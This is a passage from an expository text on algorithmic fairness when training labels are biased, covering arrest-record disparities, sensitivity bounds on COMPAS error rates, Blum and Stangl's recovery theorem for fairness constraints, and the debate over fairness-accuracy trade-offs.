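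For all violent crime, these figures imply that Black offenders were about 1.3 times as likely to be arrested as white offenders: (33.0 / 45.9) / (28.9 / 52.2) = 1.3. This seems to contradict the police records, partly because those records count most Hispanic people as white. Combining white and Hispanic people in Beck's figures lowers the ratio to 1.2. Also restricting the comparison to incidents reported to the police lowers it to 0.9, the same direction as in the police records. This second drop occurs because victims reported crimes by Black offenders more often. All three ratios are imprecise, but they show that the answer can change with how we define the groups and which offences we count.

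### Arrests for drug offences

Drug offences usually have no victim who calls the police, so arrests depend more on where officers patrol and whom they search. *Examining Racial Disparities in Drug Arrests* (Mitchell and Caudy, 2013) used a national survey that followed 8,984 Americans aged 12 to 16 in 1997. Participants reported their own drug use, drug sales, other offences and arrests. Black participants had 83% higher odds of a drug arrest than white participants by age 22, and 235% higher odds by age 27, according to the Crime and Justice Research Alliance's profile *Ojmarrh Mitchell*. Differences in drug offending, other offending and the kinds of neighbourhood where people lived did not explain the disparity.

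About 60% of participants reported at least one drug offence and about 8% reported a drug arrest, according to *Race and Drug Arrests*, which describes the project's data. So at most about 13% of those who admitted an offence can have reported an arrest. When records miss so many offenders, differences in recorded rates can mostly reflect differences in policing. If 60% of people in each of two groups commit drug offences, but the police arrest 10% of the offenders in one group and 20% in the other, the recorded rates are 6% and 12%.

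Self-reports also contain errors. If Black participants were less willing to admit drug offences, the survey would overstate how differently the police treated the groups for the same conduct. The survey is still much stronger evidence of group-dependent error against Black people than any of the comparisons for violence. It also means that no single correction suits a risk score that counts every kind of arrest.

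### From hidden reoffenders to bounds

An analyst can work out how much the reoffenders the police miss could matter without knowing how many there are or who they are. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, by Riccardo Fogliato, Max G'Sell and Alexandra Chouldechova, does this with a sensitivity analysis.

They assume that errors are one-sided, so everyone with a new arrest did reoffend. They call this implausible but use it to simplify the algebra. The unknown quantity is α, the share of a group's members who reoffended without an arrest:

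α = P(Y* = 1) − P(Y = 1)

Let α₁ be the part of this share whom the score flagged as high risk, and α₀ the part whom it did not flag, so α = α₀ + α₁. Let p_ij be the share of the group with recorded outcome i and prediction j. For example, p₀₁ is the share who were flagged but have no new arrest. Moving the hidden reoffenders to where they belong gives the true rates:

False positive rate = (p₀₁ − α₁) / (p₀₀ + p₀₁ − α)

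False negative rate = (p₁₀ + α₀) / (p₁₀ + p₁₁ + α)

Positive predictive value = (p₁₁ + α₁) / (p₀₁ + p₁₁)

The false negative rate is 1 minus the true positive rate. For a fixed α, the bounds come from the two extreme cases, in which the score flagged either all of the hidden reoffenders or none of them.

The same formulas apply to group *b* of the earlier diabetes example, where doctors missed 120 of 300 cases among 1,000 people. An auditor who knows that α is 0.12, but not whom the doctors missed, can calculate the following:

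| Hidden cases that the classifier flagged | False negative rate | False positive rate | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 120 | 52% | 23.7% | 46.5% |
| 60 of 120 | 32% | 15.1% | 65.8% |
| 96 of 120 (the truth) | 20% | 10% | 77.4% |
| 120 of 120 | 12% | 6.6% | 85.2% |

The bounds are wide even though the auditor knows the exact number of hidden cases. But once α is fixed, all three measures vary together with α₁, so the classifier cannot have both the best possible false negative rate and the worst possible false positive rate.

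### COMPAS with equal reoffence rates

In 2016, ProPublica reported that the COMPAS risk score had a higher false positive rate for Black defendants and a higher false negative rate for white defendants in Broward County, Florida. Defenders of the score replied that its predictive values were similar for both groups. A common explanation is that Black defendants were rearrested more often, and error rates and predictive values generally cannot all be equal when base rates differ. This might suggest that the disparity would disappear if both groups actually reoffended at the same rate.

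Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova tested this idea by treating the records of Black defendants as correct and setting α to 0.12 for white defendants, which makes the two reoffence rates equal. White defendants had a recorded false positive rate of 23% and a recorded false negative rate of 48%. What happens to the gaps depends on how many of the hidden white reoffenders COMPAS had flagged:

| Share of hidden white reoffenders flagged | Gap in false positive rates | Gap in false negative rates |
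|---|---|---|
| Below 23% | Narrower than recorded | Wider |
| 23% to 52% | Wider | Wider |
| Above 52% | Wider | Narrower than recorded |

COMPAS flagged 23% of white defendants recorded as non-reoffenders and 52% of those recorded as reoffenders. Moving hidden reoffenders from the first group to the second therefore raises the white false positive rate only if COMPAS flagged fewer than 23% of them, and lowers the false negative rate only if it flagged more than 52%. Both cannot happen at once, so even if reoffence rates were equal across races, at least one of the racial gaps in error rates would be as wide as before or wider.

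This result is useful because it rules out an explanation under very weak assumptions, without requiring anyone to know whom the police missed. It does not show that reoffence rates are equal. The evidence on drugs gives reason to think that the police miss more white offenders, but the evidence on robbery and assault gives little. If the records also miss Black reoffenders, each group has its own bounds, and it may be impossible to determine the direction of the true gaps without limits on how many reoffenders are hidden in each group.

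Other conclusions about COMPAS are more fragile. Its scores seem equally well calibrated for both races, but a standard statistical test would reject this if 20 more white defendants with a score of 8 out of 10 had reoffended without being recorded. If unrecorded reoffenders at each score can number at most a tenth of those recorded, 30 are enough. The test is sensitive partly because the recorded reoffending rates of the two races already differed more at score 8 than at any other score.

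Overall accuracy is just as uncertain. The *AUC*, the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender, was about 0.69 for white defendants. With α at 0.12, it could be as low as 0.51, barely better than chance, or as high as 0.84.

### A small error in Pennsylvania

Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova built a risk score from Pennsylvania data on people sentenced between 2004 and 2006, and tested it on 55,031 offenders not in the training data. Compared with recorded arrests, the score overestimated risk for white offenders relative to Black offenders. Allowing for a small error in the arrest records could remove this disparity.

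If the police had failed to arrest 1,001 white reoffenders, spread across the scores in the right way, the disparity would no longer be statistically detectable. Those 1,001 people would be only 6.9% of all white reoffenders, since the records contain another 13,552. An agency that lowered white offenders' scores to match the arrest data could then be introducing an error. If many more white reoffenders had escaped arrest, the score might even underestimate white offenders' risk.

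Whether a 6.9% difference is plausible depends on the offences. The drug survey suggests that the difference could be much larger, while the police records on robbery suggest the opposite. The analysis therefore shows that the answer depends on how the chance of arrest differs by race for the mix of offences in Pennsylvania, but it cannot determine that difference.

Arrest records alone do not give a reliable estimate of α. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova tried two standard methods of estimating miss rates from the COMPAS data. Both assume that the police miss reoffenders at random within each race and that some kinds of people are certain to reoffend. For white defendants, one method gave a miss rate of 12% to 18%, depending on the prediction model, and the other gave about 55%. The researchers do not trust these figures, because the assumptions are unlikely to hold and the models predicted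 poorly.

### Causal sensitivity analysis

Deriving new formulas for every kind of error is laborious, so Fawkes and colleagues automate it with *causal sensitivity analysis*, which covers errors in the recorded outcome, selection, and the effects of an organisation's other policies. For example, a bank that charges one group higher interest makes people in that group more likely to default, so their repayment records partly reflect the bank's own decisions.

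An auditor draws a causal graph, a diagram with arrows showing which variables may affect which others. The auditor also assumes a limit on the measurement bias, for example that at most 5% of the labels are wrong, and adds any other assumptions. A program searches all the causal models that fit both the data and these assumptions, and reports the lowest and highest possible values of a fairness measure. The search is manageable because group, outcome and prediction each have only a few possible values. If the program stops early, its bounds are still valid but may be wider than necessary.

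For COMPAS, the program reproduced the bounds from the formulas above at every point Fawkes and colleagues checked. They then removed the arrow from people's features to errors in the arrest record, which assumes that the police miss reoffenders at random within each group. Under this assumption, the true false negative rate equals the recorded one, and the other bounds are much narrower.

In the diabetes example, where doctors do miss cases at random and α is 0.12, this assumption replaces the ranges for group *b* with the true rates of 20%, 10% and 77.4%. But if doctors mostly missed the people whom the classifier also misses, the same assumption would give precise but wrong answers. Fawkes and colleagues therefore advise auditors to start with few assumptions and add others later, so that they can see which ones narrow the result.

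### How little bias it takes

Fawkes and colleagues also combined two problems in Adult, the dataset on American incomes, using a classifier trained to satisfy equalised odds. With up to 5% of labels wrong and 5% of the population missing, the gap in error rates could be the maximum possible, so the audit result doesn't rule out a gap of any size.

Part of the reason is that the 5% applies to the whole population, while the worst case can put every error in one small group. Suppose an auditor has data on 10,000 people, including 1,000 in group *b*, and 100 people in that group have a recorded positive outcome. Five percent of the labels is 500 errors. That is enough to make all 100 of the group's positive records wrong, along with 400 of its 900 negative records, so group *b*'s true positive rate could be almost anything.

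Real errors are unlikely to be arranged so badly, and an auditor who can limit the errors within each group will get narrower bounds. Calling an audit fragile in this sense means that the data and stated assumptions do not support its conclusion, not that the conclusion is probably wrong.

The combined effect of wrong labels and missing people was roughly the sum of their separate effects for gaps in false positive or false negative rates, but smaller than the sum for gaps in predictive values. Equalised odds was more fragile than either of its two parts because Fawkes and colleagues measure it by the larger of the false positive and false negative gaps.

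### Bounds when people are missing

Liu, Wang and Altman (2026), in *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models*, bound the effect of selection without asking the analyst to guess how severe it is. Their method estimates how badly a model trained on one hospital's patients could perform in the wider population. It needs three kinds of information:

- detailed hospital data on the patients
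- the population's distribution of some characteristics that affect who enters the data, such as age and income
- averages and variances in the population for the other variables

The method weights each hospital patient's prediction error by two numbers. The first corrects for characteristics whose population distribution is known. If people over 65 make up 20% of the hospital data but 40% of the population, their errors count twice. The second allows for the worst case among characteristics that also affect selection but whose joint distribution in the population is unknown. Suppose 12% of hospital patients over 65 have a certain combination of features and outcome, but 30% of the uninsured patients over 65 do. If insurance affects selection, the worst case is that everyone over 65 in the population resembles those uninsured patients, so the second weight is 30 / 12 = 2.5. The error for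 each patient over 65 with that combination then counts 2 × 2.5 = 5 times.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on 255,612 participants in All of Us, an American health research programme, by removing people from the data in a known way. They counted a bound as valid if the model's true error did not exceed it by more than a small tolerance. The bound was valid in 97% of tests, compared with 82% for the next best method. In most tests, it was also close enough to the true error to be informative. In a more realistic test, the researchers trained models on emergency patients from one hospital and treated All of Us as the wider population. The bounds for models that predict high blood pressure and diabetes were close to the true errors.

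The method assumes that a person's outcome has no further effect on whether they enter the data once we account for the characteristics that affect selection. It therefore does not apply to hospitals that see people because they are ill in ways those characteristics do not capture. It also assumes that every kind of person has some chance of entering the data, which is false if a bank never lends to some kinds of applicant. Liu and colleagues provide checks for both problems, but these rely on the same incomplete information. Small samples and strong selection can make the bound too low. The tests concern a model's average error, not differences between groups, and assume the recorded outcomes are correct.

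### Are wide bounds useful?

One could reasonably object that an auditor learns almost nothing from knowing that a false negative rate is between 12% and 52%. If every audit produces a range this wide, companies can dismiss any evidence of unfairness, and critics any evidence of fairness, by pointing to hidden errors.

The bounds do at least prevent some mistakes. Doctors in the diabetes example missed 30 cases in group *a*, so its α is 0.03, which gives these ranges:

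| | Recorded, group *a* | Possible, group *a* | Recorded, group *b* | Possible, group *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False negative rate | 20% | 18% to 28% | 20% | 12% to 52% |
| False positive rate | 12.9% | 9.1% to 13.4% | 20.2% | 6.6% to 23.7% |
| Positive predictive value | 69.7% | 69.7% to 79.4% | 46.5% | 46.5% to 85.2% |

The recorded rates suggest far more false alarms in group *b*, but the bounds show that the data do not support this claim. The data do not show that the classifier is fair either. A company that cites hidden errors in the arrest records as a defence should have to give reasons for thinking that those errors are large enough, and distributed in the right way, to explain the difference between the groups.

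Sensitivity analysis is most useful when it produces a threshold that people can compare with other evidence, such as the 6.9% in Pennsylvania. A range alone is less useful, particularly if the analyst chose α without evidence.

For diabetes, researchers can narrow the range with only 400 blood tests. In group *b*, 166 people have a flag but no diagnosis, and 654 have neither. Suppose researchers test a random 100 of the 166 and find 58 with diabetes, then test a random 300 of the 654 and find 11. Allowing for sampling error, the false negative rate then lies between about 15% and 25%, and the false positive rate between about 8% and 12%. The researchers do not need to know α in advance, because they can use the test results to estimate how many cases the doctors missed and how many of those the classifier flagged.

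The closest equivalent for offences is a confidential interview with random samples of flagged and unflagged people who have no new arrest. Some will not admit to crimes, and if honesty differs between groups, the interviews add their own group-dependent error. Victim surveys avoid that problem and can help to estimate α for violent crime, but they do not cover drug offences. Because they cannot be linked to individual risk scores, they also cannot show how many of the hidden reoffenders the score had flagged. Since arrest rates differ so much between places and offences, a court would also need local evidence and separate estimates for violent and drug offences.

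## Whether fairness constraints undo recording errors

Blood tests and interviews can reveal where records are wrong, but they take time and money. A developer might instead train on the faulty records but accept only classifiers that meet a fairness criterion in those records. Most supporters of such constraints defend them on moral grounds, but Blum and Stangl (2019) gave a reason based on accuracy. In *Recovering from Biased Data*, they proved that under certain assumptions, the constraint leads to the classifier that is most accurate for the true outcome, even though the developer never sees that outcome.

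### Blum and Stangl's theorem

Their main illustration can be put in terms of hiring. An employer receives 1,800 applications from each of two groups, and half of the applicants in each group have a strong résumé. Two thirds of applicants with strong résumés would be suitable for the job, as would one third of those with weak résumés. The most accurate rule is therefore to hire everyone with a strong résumé. What makes a résumé strong may differ between the groups, so the employer can't learn the rule from group *a* and apply it to group *b*.

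The employer's training files are complete for group *a*. For group *b*, they are missing a random two thirds of the suitable people.

| Group *b* | Strong résumé, suitable | Strong résumé, unsuitable | Weak résumé, suitable | Weak résumé, unsuitable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 600 | 300 | 300 | 600 |
| In the files | 200 | 300 | 100 | 600 |

Among group *b*'s strong résumés, unsuitable people now outnumber suitable ones by 300 to 200. Ordinary training looks for the fewest errors in the files, so it rejects everyone in group *b*. Equal opportunity prevents this:

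| Who gets hired | Errors in the files (3,000 people) | True errors (3,600 people) | Equal true positive rates in the files? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong résumés in both groups | 1,000 | 1,200 | Yes |
| Strong résumés in group *a*, nobody in group *b* | 900 | 1,500 | No |
| Nobody | 1,200 | 1,800 | Yes |
| Everybody | 1,800 | 1,800 | Yes |

Under the constraint, the employer can reject all of group *b* only by rejecting all of group *a* too, which adds 300 errors in group *a*'s files. The best option is then to hire the applicants with strong résumés in both groups. The employer could also meet the constraint by hiring only some of these applicants in each group, but Blum and Stangl show that the number of errors changes linearly between hiring none of them and hiring all of them, so hiring some never produces fewer errors than the better of those two options.

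The best rule stays eligible because random omissions leave the true positive rate unchanged. It selects two-thirds of group *b*'s suitable people (600 of 900) and two-thirds of those who are in the files (200 of 300).

The theorem covers a more general process. A person's true outcome differs from the best rule's prediction with probability η, which is one third in the example. Group *b* makes up a share r of the population. Its suitable members stay in the data with probability s₁ and its unsuitable members with probability s₀. Somebody then records a share m of the remaining suitable members as unsuitable. Equal opportunity recovers the best rule if

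(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r × [(1 − η) × s₁ × (1 − 2m) − η × s₀] > 0

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r × [(1 − η) × s₀ − η × s₁ × (1 − 2m)] > 0

The first inequality means that the best rule makes fewer errors in the files than rejecting everybody, and the second means that it makes fewer than accepting everybody. In the hiring example, both hold if group *b* is at most three quarters of the population. Above that share, group *a*'s accurate files can no longer outweigh group *b*'s faulty ones. If group *b* is at most a quarter of the population and η is below one third, both inequalities hold however many people are missing or mislabelled, as long as some suitable members of group *b* still have correct records.

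This result is surprisingly strong, but it depends on several assumptions. The best rule must accept the same share of each group and be equally accurate in both, which implies equal base rates. Group *a*'s data must be correct, and group *b*'s must contain no false positive records. The omissions and mistakes in group *b* must be random among people with the same true outcome. Blum and Stangl also assume unlimited data and do not address how a computer would find the best constrained classifier.

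### Why other criteria fail more often

A constraint can fail because the best rule violates it in the files. Demographic parity can fail this way when people are missing from the files. The best hiring rule accepts 900 of group *a*'s 1,800 files, or 50%, but only 500 of group *b*'s 1,200, or 42%. To equalize these rates, the employer would have to hire some people with weak résumés in group *b* or turn away some with strong résumés in group *a*. Favier and colleagues describe this selection problem.

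Equalised odds still works when suitable people are missing from the files, because the false positive rate depends only on unsuitable people, who all still have files. It can fail when suitable people are mislabelled. Suppose everyone in group *b* has a file, but half of the suitable people are recorded as unsuitable. The best rule then has a recorded false positive rate of 600 / 1,350 = 44% in group *b* and 33% in group *a*, so it violates equalised odds.

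Blum and Stangl also consider reweighting, in which the employer counts group *b*'s positive examples more heavily until positives make up the same share of group *b* as of group *a*. In the hiring example, each of group *b*'s positives would count three times, which restores the correct majority of 600 to 300 among strong résumés.

| Method | Suitable people missing | Suitable people mislabelled | Both |
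|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | Works | Works | Works |
| Equalised odds | Works | Fails | Fails |
| Demographic parity | Fails | Works | Fails in general |
| Reweighting | Works | Works | Can fail |

"Works" assumes that any conditions above that apply to the case are met. The entry for demographic parity under mislabelling differs from the conclusion of Blum and Stangl, who state that demographic parity has similar limitations there. Their argument concerns people missing from the files. Mislabelling doesn't change who is in the files, so the best rule still accepts half of each group.

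Reweighting can fail when the two errors cancel out in the recorded rate of positives. Suppose 200 of 800 people in group *b* are suitable and their résumés identify them perfectly. If 400 unsuitable people are missing from the files and half of the suitable people are recorded as unsuitable, the files contain 100 positives among 400 people. This matches the true rate of 25%, so reweighting changes nothing. But the 200 suitable people now have 100 positive and 100 negative labels, so rejecting them fits the labels as well as hiring them does, although equal opportunity still works in this case.

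### A constraint can move a cut-off but not reorder people

Sharma and Deshpande (2024), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, give a more general explanation of these results. If q is a person's true chance of a positive outcome, then in Blum and Stangl's model the recorded chance in group *b* is

(1 − m) × q / (q + (s₀ / s₁) × (1 − q))

In the hiring example, this turns the true chances of 2/3 and 1/3 into 2/5 and 1/7. Both numbers are too low, but people with strong résumés still rank above people with weak ones. The other forms of bias that Sharma and Deshpande study also preserve this ranking. The most accurate classifier under equal opportunity or demographic parity applies a separate cut-off to each group's ranking, so the records only need to rank people correctly within each group. The constraint then sets group *b*'s cut-off using group *a*'s accurate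 data.

A constraint of this kind therefore can't repair errors that change the order of people within a group. If doctors overlook most cases among young people in group *b*, an ill 30-year-old may rank below a healthier 60-year-old, and no single cut-off for the group corrects that.

Sharma and Deshpande also show that Blum and Stangl's two inequalities are necessary as well as sufficient. If either fails, equal opportunity does not recover the best rule. They then relax the other assumptions:

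- **Unequal predictability:** Some people's outcomes may be harder to predict than others', as long as the best rule is wrong about each kind of person less than a fixed share of the time.
- **Abstaining:** For any distribution of data, the developer can compare the constrained classifier with one that may decline to decide. If declining costs a quarter as much as an error, the ideal classifier declines whenever a person's chance is between 25% and 75%. The constrained classifier agrees with it about everyone else, provided that the ideal classifier's decisions about those people satisfy equal opportunity and the two inequalities hold with η set to a quarter.
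- **Restricted classifiers:** If the developer can use only a certain type of classifier, the constraint recovers the best one if small distortions of the data would not change which one is best. The allowed bias is much smaller here. If group *b* is a fifth of the population, nobody is missing and the classifier tolerates distortions of 5%, recovery is certain only while at most 25% of suitable people are mislabelled.

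The first extension has to assume that the rule has equal true positive rates in both groups. Sharma and Deshpande assume only that the groups have equal base rates and that the rule accepts equal shares of both, and conclude that it satisfies equal opportunity. But suppose half of each group has a strong résumé, and résumés predict suitability perfectly in group *a* and are wrong for 30% of people in group *b*. Both base rates are 50%, yet accepting everyone with a strong résumé gives true positive rates of 100% and 70%. Requiring equal opportunity would exclude this rule, which is the best one, even if the records were perfect.

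Their condition for demographic parity has a similar gap. When nobody is missing, it is identical to the condition for equal opportunity, which supports the table above. But it also holds in an example where half of group *b*'s suitable people are missing and Blum and Stangl show that recovery is impossible. The condition therefore cannot guarantee recovery in that example if the developer checks parity on the files.

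Recovery can also fail when bias accumulates, for instance because each year's decisions become the next year's training data. Sharma and Deshpande conclude that equal opportunity cannot keep recovering the best rule indefinitely if every round also removes some of group *b*'s negative records. Even mislabelling alone causes problems in practice, because it can leave very few positive records for estimating a true positive rate. If each round mislabels 20% of the remaining positives, only about 11% are left after ten rounds, so a group with 300 suitable people would have about 32 positive records.

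### Putting the error into the training

A developer can model the recording error instead of constraining the classifier. Jiang and Nachum (2019) proposed an early method of this kind in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*. They assume that the true labels satisfy a chosen fairness criterion, and that the recorded labels are as close to the true ones as possible given some amount of bias. This is meant to describe a person who tries to label accurately but has unconscious prejudices. If the criterion is demographic parity, the assumptions imply that the bias multiplies the odds of a positive label by a constant factor in each group.

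The developer can reverse this with weights:

1. Train a classifier and compare its rates of positive decisions across groups.
2. If a group's rate is too low, give more weight to its positive examples and less to its negative ones.
3. Retrain, and repeat until the rates match.

Jiang and Nachum prove that training on the recorded labels with the right weights is equivalent to training on the true labels, except that some kinds of people count more than they otherwise would. This method leaves the recorded labels unchanged, which Jiang and Nachum consider an advantage because a court might regard edited labels as falsified data.

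Favier and colleagues derive a constant factor on the odds for selection, not for cases missed at random. If doctors miss 40% of cases at random, true risks of 10%, 50% and 90% become recorded risks of 6%, 30% and 54%. The odds fall by factors of 1.7, 2.3 and 7.7, so no single weight can restore all three. A weight that corrects the middle risk produces estimates of 13%, 50% and 73%. These estimates preserve the order of the risks, and a 50% cut-off still gives correct yes-or-no decisions, but a doctor who relied on the scores themselves would underestimate the highest risks.

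Adriaensen and colleagues' method can model random misses directly. During training, their logic program adjusts the classifier's estimate of the true label for misses before it is compared with the recorded label. With a miss rate of 40%, an estimate of 50% becomes 30%, which matches the recorded rate, so training no longer pushes the estimate down. However, someone has to supply the miss rate.

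Adriaensen and colleagues adapted Baumann and colleagues' generator to produce artificial test data. Its parameters for real disadvantage in the outcome and for recording errors have equivalent effects on the labels, so Adriaensen and colleagues combine them as "label bias". This is convenient for testing a correction, but on a real dataset the same correction could remove an error or erase a real difference, and the labels would look alike in both cases.

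*Fair Learning with Biased Labels*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, addresses uncertainty about the error rates. It assumes that group-dependent noise has corrupted the labels of data drawn from an unbiased distribution. Its minimax method accounts for unfavourable possibilities instead of relying on one estimate of the noise. The developer minimises the error on the recorded labels minus a correction given by a formula, which requires only the biased data. On partly artificial datasets, the method improved both accuracy and fairness for the unbiased distribution, compared with unconstrained training. This is a weak comparison, because equal opportunity alone beats unconstrained training in Blum and Stangl's model. The unbiased distribution is also an assumption, so the method does not solve the problem that recorded rates cannot reveal the true ones.

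These methods aim for correct decisions or equal error rates. *On Group Sufficiency Under Label Bias* (Zhang, Salaudeen and Ghassemi, 2025) instead studies calibration when only biased labels are available. The goal is for scores to be equally well calibrated for the true outcome in every group.

### Simulations in which the truth is known

To see whether a repair works, researchers need more accurate labels for testing than for training. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, reports such a test for lending, with 100,000 artificial applicants in each simulation. In the simulations, women and men are equally creditworthy, but bank clerks are stricter with women about repayment deadlines, so the files understate how reliably women repay. Baumann trained a classifier on these files under various fairness constraints and compared its decisions with true creditworthiness.

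Only demographic parity and hiding gender from the classifier closed the gaps between women and men. Requiring equal true positive rates did not, which seems to contradict Blum and Stangl.

The outcome depends on who loses a positive label. In Blum and Stangl's model, qualified people lose it at random. In Baumann's simulation, the clerks' strictness lowers every woman's underlying score by the same amount, so the women who lose their label are mostly those who were only just creditworthy. Suppose 300 women would repay, but the 100 with the lowest scores have no positive label in the files. A cut-off that accepts the best 240 of the 300 has a true positive rate of 80%, but its recorded rate is 100% because it accepts all 200 women with a positive label. If the rate for men is 80%, equal opportunity requires the bank to accept only 160 of those 200 women. The true rate for women then falls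 to 53%, so the constraint adds to the harm.

Demographic parity succeeds here because every woman's score is too low by the same amount, so women are still ranked correctly against each other. Baumann also simulated clerks who are stricter with low-paid women and more lenient with well-paid women. Demographic parity still equalised the rates of positive decisions, but had little effect on the other gaps. The correct number of women got loans, but they were often not the women who would have repaid. Baumann describes the earlier success as an artefact of the uniform shift.

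A developer who sees only the recorded data would not notice the failures, because the classifier can look fair on that data. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (2020) constructs a small example of a classifier that wrongly appears fair.

Hiding gender from the classifier worked in both simulations because the other features were unrelated to gender, so the classifier could not learn the clerks' bias. In real data, some of the other features are usually related to gender, and a classifier could still learn the bias through them.

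### What happens in real datasets

Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, measured how much the connection between features and group matters. They used seven public datasets and compared two different pairs of groups in one of them. In the training data, they changed some of the disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative. They left the test data unchanged and applied no fairness constraint, so the experiment measures the damage a repair would have to undo. They also trained a model to guess people's group from the other features. The last column below shows how well it did, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is a perfect ranking.

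| Dataset and groups | Gap in true positive rates, original labels | Gap with 20% of positive labels changed | Gap with all positive labels changed | How well features reveal the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income), men and women | 8 points | 21 points | 55 points | 0.93 |
| NIH (chest images), men and women | 1 point | 9 points | 48 points | 1.00 |
| Folktables (employment), white and other | 5 points | 5 points | 9 points | 0.68 |
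| COMPAS (reoffending), white and Black | 17 points | 21 points | 15 points | 0.69 |

When the features predicted group membership, the model learned the false labels for that group and the gap became very large. When Ceccon and colleagues removed the most predictive of these features from the Adult data, the same label errors had less effect. Hiding the group variable alone would therefore have done little to reduce the gap in the Adult or NIH data.

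The gaps between groups in the lower rows are small, but the classifier misses more actual positives in both groups. In the Folktables and COMPAS data, the true positive rate fell even for the advantaged group, because a model that cannot tell the groups apart applies what it learned from the false labels to everyone.

Leaving people out of the training data did much less damage. Even when Ceccon and colleagues removed the disadvantaged group entirely, the gap increased significantly in only two of the eight comparisons. But they removed people regardless of outcome, whereas in Blum and Stangl's harmful case the missing examples are mostly positive. Baumann likewise found that randomly omitting members of one group had no effect, but that omitting those with low values of a relevant feature created large gaps.

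In six of the eight comparisons with 20% of positive labels changed, leaving the disadvantaged group out of the training data gave a smaller gap than including it. Most of the differences were within the variation between training runs, so this is weak evidence for excluding the group. The result does suggest that collecting more data about a group helps little if the new labels are wrong in the same way as the old ones.

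These tests treat the original labels as correct. For COMPAS, those labels are arrest records, so recording errors may already affect the original 17-point gap.

Ceccon and colleagues also propose a way to detect label bias without outside data, by checking whether a model separates positive from negative records less well in the disadvantaged group. The measure changed when they added errors. However, a model can also separate one group's records less well because the features are less informative about its members, even if every label is right. In that case, a fairness constraint really does reduce accuracy.

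### Is the trade-off between fairness and accuracy an artefact?

A fairness constraint can never improve accuracy on the training data, because it only removes options. But if the records are wrong, the target should be accuracy on the true outcomes, which a constraint can improve. In the hiring example, equal opportunity lowers accuracy in the files from 70% to 67% but raises accuracy on the true outcomes of all applicants from 58% to 67%. *Fair Learning with Biased Labels* argues that the trade-off many researchers assume between fairness and accuracy results in part from a category error, the failure to distinguish the record from the construct.

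Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, model a case where the labels are correct but the features are a noisier record of ability for the disadvantaged group, which makes its qualified and unqualified members harder to tell apart. They prove, using an approximation to the error rates, that equal opportunity then reduces accuracy for at least one group. They also prove that there are always "ideal" feature distributions for which the same fair classifier is the most accurate.

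Their example is an exam in which half of each group is qualified. In group *a*, unqualified people average 0 points and qualified people 4. In group *b*, the averages are 1 and 4. The standard deviation is 1 for qualified and unqualified people in both groups. The best cut-off for group *a* is 2 points, which misses 2.3% of qualified people. In group *b*, the best cut-off is 2.5, and equal opportunity requires lowering it to 2.

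| Group *b* | Qualified people rejected | Unqualified people accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off of 2.5 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 93.3% |
| Cut-off of 2 | 2.3% | 15.9% | 90.9% |
| Cut-off of 2, with "ideal" scores | 2.3% | 2.3% | 97.7% |

The "ideal" scores are what group *b* would score if its unqualified members averaged 0 points, as in group *a*. The trade-off disappears in the last row because that row uses these scores instead of the actual exam scores. A college that uses the real exam with a cut-off of 2 will still admit 15.9% of group *b*'s unqualified applicants. Since the labels in this model are correct, the college's loss of accuracy is real.

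The existence of ideal distributions is also weak evidence about the construct. Dutta and colleagues build these distributions so that the fair classifier performs best, and acknowledge that they are not unique. They suggest choosing ones close to the observed distributions, but this doesn't guarantee accuracy because the observed data are biased. Finding out whether group *b*'s unqualified members would score 0 on a better exam requires data from such an exam.

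The claim that the trade-off is an artefact is therefore true in some cases but not in general. A constraint does not reduce true accuracy if the most accurate classifier for the true outcome already satisfies it. Blum and Stangl assume this in their model. Otherwise the trade-off remains, even with perfect records. Demographic parity reduces accuracy if a highly accurate classifier is available and base rates really differ, and in Baumann's simulations the loss grew with the real difference between the groups. Equal opportunity reduces accuracy if the most accurate classifier finds a smaller share of the true cases in one group.

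The clinic described earlier flags every high-risk patient, which finds 80% of true cases in group *a* and 60% in group *b*. To reach 80% in group *b*, it would have to flag half of that group's low-risk patients, which would find 40 more cases and cause 360 more false alarms. Reducing group *a*'s rate to 60% would add far fewer errors. The clinic would stop flagging a quarter of that group's high-risk patients, missing 60 more cases and avoiding 40 false alarms. This second option is therefore the most accurate classifier with equal true positive rates, but it harms group *a* and helps nobody in group *b*. Dutta and colleagues find the same pattern in their model, where the best constrained solution keeps the disadvantaged group's classifier and worsens the other group's.

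They recommend collecting more information instead. An additional feature improves the best possible classifier for a group exactly when it contains information about the outcome that the existing features lack. Suppose group *b* takes a second exam, on which unqualified people average 1 point and qualified people 2, with the same standard deviation as before. The best accuracy for group *b* rises from 93.3% to 94.3% without a fairness constraint and from 90.9% to 92.7% with equal opportunity, so the accuracy lost to the constraint falls from 2.4 percentage points to 1.6.

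## What fairness requires when the groups really differ

Better information can make selection more accurate, but it may also confirm that fewer people in one group are qualified. Suppose a company has 500 apprenticeships and 1,000 applicants from each of two groups. It watches every applicant work for a week. Assume that this measures skill without error. The company finds that 300 people in group *a* and 200 in group *b* can do the job. The difference exists because group *b*'s schools taught less mathematics.

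No repair of the data can remove this gap, because the recorded rates are already the true ones. Recording another 50 members of group *b* as qualified would not teach them any mathematics. The company has three other options:

| | Places for group *a* | Places for group *b* | Unqualified apprentices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the gap and hire on skill | 300 | 200 | 0 |
| Change the decision rule and give each group half the places | 250 | 250 | 50 |
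| Change the circumstances with a course that brings 100 more members of group *b* up to standard, then give each group half the places | 250 | 250 | 0 |

The course removes the conflict between equal rates and skill, but it takes time and somebody has to pay for it. Until it is complete, the company must choose between the first two rows.

### The argument from unjust causes

Hertweck and colleagues reconstruct a moral argument for demographic parity in such cases and then test it. It starts from recording errors. Applicants do not control the errors in their files, so it is unfair if they lose a job because of them. But applicants do not control which schools they attended either. If lack of responsibility makes the first loss unfair, it seems to make the second unfair too. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

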